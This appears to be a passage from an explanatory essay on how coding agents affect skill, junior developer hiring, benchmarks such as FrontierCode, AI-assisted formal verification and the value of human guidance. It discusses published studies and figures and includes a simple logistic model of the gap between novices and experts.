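Both programming experiments took at most about two hours and tested people right after the task. People who coded by hand might forget what they learned within a month, or agent users might pick up the missing concepts on their next project.

Agents may also let people attempt more projects. If someone learns a quarter less from each task, as the quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial might suggest, they would need to do a third more tasks to learn as much overall. In that trial, AI saved less than a tenth of the time, which is far too little to make up the difference. An agent that saves half the time could make it up if the person spends the saved time on new problems. But learning probably doesn't add up this simply, because an engineer who works briefly on twenty systems may never see how one of them fails after three years.

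*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how working with AI affects skill over time. In the model, people gain skill by working and can also lose it. They differ in how well they judge AI's output, which changes how much effort they make, and over time the population splits into high-skill and low-skill groups. If the model is right, a gap that agents narrow this year could widen over a decade. No long-term data on coding agents exist yet to test it.

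### Jobs for early-career developers

Most engineers learned on the job, so hiring affects the supply of skill as much as teaching does. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

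The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. The pattern is the same in software development, where Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* shows a large fall in employment for developers aged 22 to 25, smaller falls for the next-youngest groups and growth among older ones. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) puts the fall among young developers at 20%, while American software job listings rose 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles.

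Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to AI. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or account for rising interest rates and remote work. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. But exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys.

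Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but 9 points after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. Employers may have cut back on graduates for other reasons, or AI may be replacing knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

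Coding agents in particular cannot have started the decline, because they became common only in 2025. According to the dashboard, the declines before 2024 had mainly other causes. But the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, while agents were spreading fast.

*Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that job postings for beginner developers fell 27% in four years while senior pay jumped, but that period began just after the pandemic hiring boom peaked. The unemployment rate among recent computing graduates is about 7.1%, which *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) attributes partly to the huge numbers who enrolled during the boom.

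These figures count against the writer Cal Newport's prediction, described in Smith's *Will AI Coding Assistants “Deskill” Us?*, that companies will need only lower-skilled, lower-paid workers who direct agents. So far, employers have moved towards experienced people instead. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told an interviewer the company hires more of them because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

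Anthropic's own hiring shows why percentages can mislead. Wilmers and colleagues found that juniors fell from 27% of its technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. But the company also tripled in size within a year, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an account of the study by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. If the technical staff grew as fast, Anthropic would employ about twice as many juniors as before. However, about a third of its machine-learning managers said that AI had led them to hire fewer people. Outside researchers questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, since the company was about to go public (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt*, 2026).

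### Who pays to train the next seniors

A firm can gain from hiring only seniors even if the whole industry loses by it. Suppose a junior costs $100,000 a year, takes up $20,000 of a senior colleague's time and does routine work worth $80,000, so that training them costs the firm $40,000 a year. If an agent can do the same routine work for $10,000, the junior's work is worth only $10,000, and the cost of training rises to $110,000. The firm may never recover that money, because a trained engineer can leave for a competitor. *A proposal* (2026), an essay about hiring junior engineers, describes how everyone benefits from a supply of trained seniors but would prefer that another company paid to train them.

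The example assumes that juniors do only what an agent could do alone. At the company that ordered a doubling of output, developers in the lowest grade also produced more with AI. If agents let juniors do work they couldn't do before, hiring them may still be worthwhile.

*A proposal* makes a similar case based on firms' self-interest. Juniors are cheaper and easier to find than seniors, who accounted for 71% of the growth in software job postings between May 2025 and May 2026. The essay blames much of the collapse in junior hiring on firms not yet knowing how to interview for the changed job. It suggests giving candidates one AI system that plays a customer and another to build with, then seeing who works out what the customer needs. Some firms use internships to find good juniors. Shopify expanded its programme from about 100 interns a year to more than 1,000, and Cloudflare set a goal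 of 1,111 for 2026. Small firms often lack the money and senior staff to do this.

Pay could also adjust. The economist Gary Becker argued in the 1960s that workers pay for general training by accepting lower wages while they learn. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had cut the number of young workers in exposed jobs without cutting their base pay. Higher senior salaries should make training worthwhile again, but only after a delay. If it takes eight years to become a senior engineer, firms that skipped juniors in 2024 will not face a shortage until about 2032, and juniors they hire then will not be senior until 2040.

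Newcomers can also learn outside companies through programs like Google Summer of Code, which pairs them with mentors on open-source projects. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) argues that generative AI is disrupting this route and making mentors more important.

The problem may extend beyond engineers. In Anthropic's session data, people succeeded with an agent largely because they understood the task, and they often gained that understanding in junior jobs. An accountant may have learned to split the tax on a partial refund by processing hundreds of refunds as a trainee, work that an agent can also do. The fall in young people's employment persists when researchers leave out computer occupations.

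## Whether better models reduce the need for skill

A shortage of trained engineers would matter less if future agents could work without them. On this view, skilled users get more from agents because they supply requirements the request left out, check the result, and keep the software sound as it changes. Agents are getting better at all three much faster than people are, so the advantage of skill should shrink until a beginner's request works as well as an engineer's. Masad thinks agents are most of the way to that point.

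The argument could fail if agents improve slowly at any of these jobs, or if skilled users contribute something else, such as knowing what is worth building. Skilled users might also respond to better agents by taking on harder work.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Passing a project's tests is a lower standard than satisfying its maintainers. METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing changes that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote for real projects. The agents could not respond to reviewers' comments, as a human contributor could, and METR does not consider the result a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

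In June 2026, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode, a benchmark (a fixed set of graded tasks) for this higher standard. It is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The agent works alone on a copy of a project, with one issue to resolve. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's criteria, which cover whether the change works, breaks anything else, and follows the project's conventions.

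Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version from October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. An agent that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero for the task. Otherwise its score depends on which criteria it meets and their weights. Many criteria cover things a good engineer would infer. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent should fix both. If strangers can cancel bookings through the tennis club's website, the secretary would want the agent to check the phone version too, even if she mentioned only the website.

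| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The new tasks have more blocking criteria and require larger changes, with 89% more lines of code in the model solutions. Kimi K3 lost almost three times as many points as the best model, so stronger models seem to cope much better as the unstated demands grow. This supports the view that the advantage of skill is temporary. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. A failed attempt scores zero and a successful one scores at most 100%, so if all tasks count equally, Fable 5.2 must have met every blocking criterion in at least 49.1% of its attempts.

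The user still has to know which attempts failed. A maintainer can tell by reading the change, but an amateur who gets a working program may not see anything wrong. This is the amplification argument's claim that only someone who knows better will catch a bad default. A model with a higher score produces fewer bad defaults, but they are no easier to spot.

A more capable model also isn't always better at meeting unstated requirements. In the replay experiment by Deng and colleagues, a stronger model repeated security flaws about as often as the baseline model. They compared models available at the same time, so the result doesn't show whether later generations will do better.

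Agents do best when someone has made the goal measurable. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Berkeley benchmark in which researchers deleted the key code behind 48 published computer science papers and gave agents five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that outperformed the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48. The same model scored 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0, where much of the standard is unwritten and known only to maintainers. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that turning a vague wish into a measurable goal may remain valuable for longer than writing code did.

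### What a proof covers

Tests check a program on some inputs. Formal verification can cover every input in a stated range by proving mathematically that the program has a certain property, with a computer checking each step of the proof. This used to take a lot of expert labor. Experts spent years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, which has only about 8,700 lines of code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

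The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned the property each test checked into a mathematical statement that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote the proof, and the core of Rocq, a proof-checking program, checked it. Rocq rejects any step that doesn't follow, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. Claude also fixed bugs it found on the way.

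This could help amateurs a great deal, since they could rely on a proof they can't read. But each proof covers only a particular entry point to the library, on a simplified model of one type of processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and one task at a time. It also covers only the property someone chose to prove. A library that is proved never to crash can still give the wrong answer every time, and a booking site with the same proof can still show every member's phone number to strangers.

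*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and about what. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, which has an interest in that conclusion, but their examples are good. When a research team asked Claude to describe mathematically how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, Claude returned essentially the textbook method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% on syntax and about 46% on matching the real program.

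A proof can also be about the wrong statement. In another of their examples, an AI system had to translate a deliberately false algebraic claim that if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3^(x+2) is 9 times 3^x. The system's version required x to be a whole number. No whole number makes 3^x equal 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

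The tennis club's secretary could run into the same problem. She might ask for proof that two members can never hold the same court at the same time, and the agent might instead prove that no two bookings have the same booking number. That proof is valid but doesn't rule out double bookings, and she can't read the formal statement to notice the mistake. She could ask the agent for examples of what the rule allows and forbids, and check that it forbids two bookings for court 2 at six on Tuesday, but the examples might not match the formal statement.

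Agents can do some of this checking as well. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into the proof language Lean. The agents tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent had to accept the result. By early November they had finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of the program. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash Python or corrupt its memory. The testing addresses much of the worry that a translation doesn't match the original code. But it needs an existing program to compare against, so it can't show whether a new booking site does what its owner wanted.

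Experts also seem to be needed less. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a verification specialist had to guide Claude Code through a whole project as its "project manager", but thought experts might eventually become unnecessary. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) thinks AI has made formal verification mainstream in the past year, but warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified" and that verified systems can still have bugs.

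A platform could give every program some properties, such as never crashing or never letting one user read another's records. Other properties depend on the product, such as the club's rule about how many courts a member may hold, which the secretary knows but an engineer doesn't. If agents learn to translate such rules reliably, checking will depend less on engineering skill and more on domain expertise.

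### Keeping software in good order

There is less evidence that agents are taking over maintenance. FrontierCode's criteria include reusing existing code and writing tests that would catch real bugs, both of which make later changes easier. But the benchmark grades a single change to a project that experienced people have kept well organized for years. A vibe-coded site may have no good structure for the agent to follow, and apps in the experiments by Vir and colleagues lost earlier rules as requests accumulated. A maintenance benchmark would have to have agents make dozens of changes to the same project and grade it at the end.

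Agents can already catch things maintainers miss. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the model solution differs from the change the project merged, and reviews by people and AI often found unusual cases that the merged change got wrong. In one task, an agent found a security hole in the code the project was using, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

Cognition's statements show that this question is unsettled. In July, its head of research, Silas Alberti, called Claude Fable 5 the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight. He said this in *Working at the frontier* (2026), a customer story on the website of Anthropic, which sells the model. In October, Cognition wrote that software engineering by agents "remains far from solved", partly because models struggle to foresee the long-term effects of their changes. Both statements can be true, since an engineer can leave an agent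 running overnight and check its work in the morning.

### What people add to an agent working alone

If agents no longer needed people, an agent that wrote its own instructions would do as well as one guided by a person. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 20 experiments with 737 people. The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal using code written by OpenAI's GPT-5. In each round, a person or GPT-5 compared the latest drawing with the previous one, kept the better one and wrote an instruction for improving it. The main experiment had 30 chains of 15 rounds, three for each of ten animals. People chose the drawings and wrote the instructions in one version, and GPT-5 did both in another. Other people then rated how closely the drawings matched the originals.

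After one round, the two versions were about equally good. By the fifteenth, the drawings people had directed were 23% better than at the start, while those GPT-5 had directed were worse. The pattern was the same when one person worked alone through all 15 rounds, so it didn't come from combining several people's ideas.

| Who wrote the instructions | Who chose between versions | Rating in the last rounds |
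|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-5 | 2.88 |
| People | People | About 2.70 |
| GPT-5 | People | 2.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.81 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | About 1.7 |

The difference between the top two rows could be due to chance, so people could let AI do the choosing as long as they gave the instructions. People's instructions averaged 18 words and were mostly about what to change, while GPT-5's averaged 755 words and described the picture in detail. Limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't help, and neither did letting it see the drawing as well as the code.

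The models are old by current standards. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro came out that November. With Claude Opus 4.5 in charge, the gap to people was less than half as wide as with GPT-5, which supports the view that better models will close it. But Gemini 3 Pro closed very little of the gap, and neither Claude's nor Gemini's drawings improved from round to round. GPT-5 wrote all the drawing code in these comparisons, whichever model was in charge.

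*VibeJam* (Balepur, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to real software. Thirteen computer science undergraduates made 22 browser games with Aider, an open-source coding agent. For each task, the agent also made two games alone, one from a single prompt and one after seven further prompts based on its own suggestions. Nearly all the games did what the task required, but the students' games scored higher than the agent's on enjoyment, creativity and style.

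Two of the researchers gave the scores, and they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement). The students sent a median of seven prompts per game but an average of almost 13, so some put in far more effort than the agent did alone. The platform's pilot test used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. If the main study used it too, its agent was already far behind the best ones when the paper appeared.

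These experiments are evidence that agents need a person, but not that the person must be skilled. Drawing an animal takes no knowledge of programming, and Hu and colleagues picked the task partly because non-experts would find it easy. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study could program, but the study had no group of non-programmers to compare them with. People contributed a sense of what looked wrong or would be fun to play, which an amateur can have as much as an engineer. The club's secretary may well be better than an engineer at directing an agent to build a site for her members.

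### Why the gap can widen before it closes

Even if the advantage of skill is temporary, it need not shrink steadily. When agents are very weak, experts and novices both fail, so skill makes little difference. When agents are very strong, both succeed. The gap is widest in between. A simple formula shows the effect:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(A − D + S))

P is the chance of success, A the agent's ability, D the difficulty of the task and S the user's skill. Let S be 0 for a novice and 1 for an expert:

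| Ability minus difficulty (A − D) | Novice succeeds | Expert succeeds | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 5% | 3 |
| −2 | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 2 | 88% | 95% | 7 |
| 4 | 98% | 99% | 1 |

A value of about 1 for skill fits Anthropic's session data surprisingly well. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions and experts in about a third, a difference in S of about 1.0. The rates of at least partial success, 77% and 91%, give a difference of about 1.1. But users are on different sides of the peak for the two measures. If tasks stayed the same while agents improved, the formula predicts that the gap in verified success would first widen from about 18 points to 24, while the gap in partial success would shrink from the start. A wider gap next year would therefore not prove that skill is becoming permanently more valuable.

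The formula is only an illustration, and it assumes that skill is worth the same with every agent. If better agents also relied less on the user's instructions, S would shrink and the gap would close sooner.

### Do skilled users move on to harder work?

The main reply to the argument is that the work gets harder too. When agents improve, skilled people stop using them for tasks that have become easy and attempt ones that were impossible before. In the formula, A and D rise together and the gap stays the same. Engineers who once asked an agent for a function now ask for a whole service, and a beginner who tries the same will get stuck at the same point as before.

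Some evidence fits the idea that skill still matters as models improve. In Anthropic's sessions, the gap between software workers and other occupations stayed at five points over seven months, while the estimated value of the tasks rose by about a quarter. But occupation is a poor stand-in for skill, and the mix of users was changing. Similarly, when Cognition made the tasks in FrontierCode harder, the gap between the best and worst of the eight models it compared grew from 11 points to 28. However, Cognition set out to write tasks that the best models would fail. Such a test will always show room for improvement, but it doesn't measure how many people need those tasks done.

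That is the weakest part of the reply. The tennis club needs a site that takes bookings safely, and it won't need a more ambitious one when agents improve. Once an agent can build and look after that site for a beginner, the engineer's advantage on that job is gone for good, even if engineers are busy with something harder. The reply holds across the economy only if customers want enough harder software and will pay for it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that use of new apps was flat, which suggests that demand doesn't automatically grow with supply, though harder software for banks or factories wouldn't show up in an app store.

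The harder work may also require different skills. If the difficult part becomes deciding what a hospital's records system should do, an experienced nurse may have a bigger advantage than an experienced programmer. The gap between skilled and unskilled users would remain, but different people would be on each side of it. Amateurs also take on more as agents improve, and engineers won't necessarily expand what they take on any faster.

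### Measurements that would tell the two views apart

Timing or grading people on a fixed set of tasks, year after year, would not settle the matter. Both views predict that the gap on old tasks will close eventually. They differ about the tasks that people want done at the time, so researchers need to measure both:

| If this is true | Gap on the same old tasks | Gap on the tasks people now want done |
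|---|---|---|
| The advantage of skill is temporary | Closes | Closes |
| Skilled users move on to harder work | Closes | Stays open |
| Agents keep needing skilled direction | Stays open | Stays open |

The choice of new tasks matters most. If researchers picked the hardest jobs that agents could almost do, the gap would stay open because of that choice. They could instead randomly sample the jobs people are paying for, such as those on freelance marketplaces, and weight each by its price.

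Each year, the researchers would recruit new groups of amateurs and engineers and test their knowledge of programming and of the subject separately, before anyone used an agent. A randomly chosen half of each group would use the current agent and the rest an old one, so that the researchers could tell improvements in the agents from changes in the people. This requires old agents to remain available, which companies don't guarantee. The researchers would report each group's success rate as well as the gap, because a gap of 15 points could mean that agents are still too weak for skill to help much or that beginners have nearly caught up. After six months, they would ask the same people to change what they had built, since upkeep is the part of the argument with the least evidence.

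A simpler version could start now with the opening requests in SWE-chat. Researchers could rate how well each user understood the task, then give the same requests to each new generation of agents and grade the results. If knowledgeable users' requests stopped producing better software than other users' requests, agents would have learned to fill in what the other users left out. This test would not measure what skilled users contribute later in a session, when they notice and correct the agent's mistakes.
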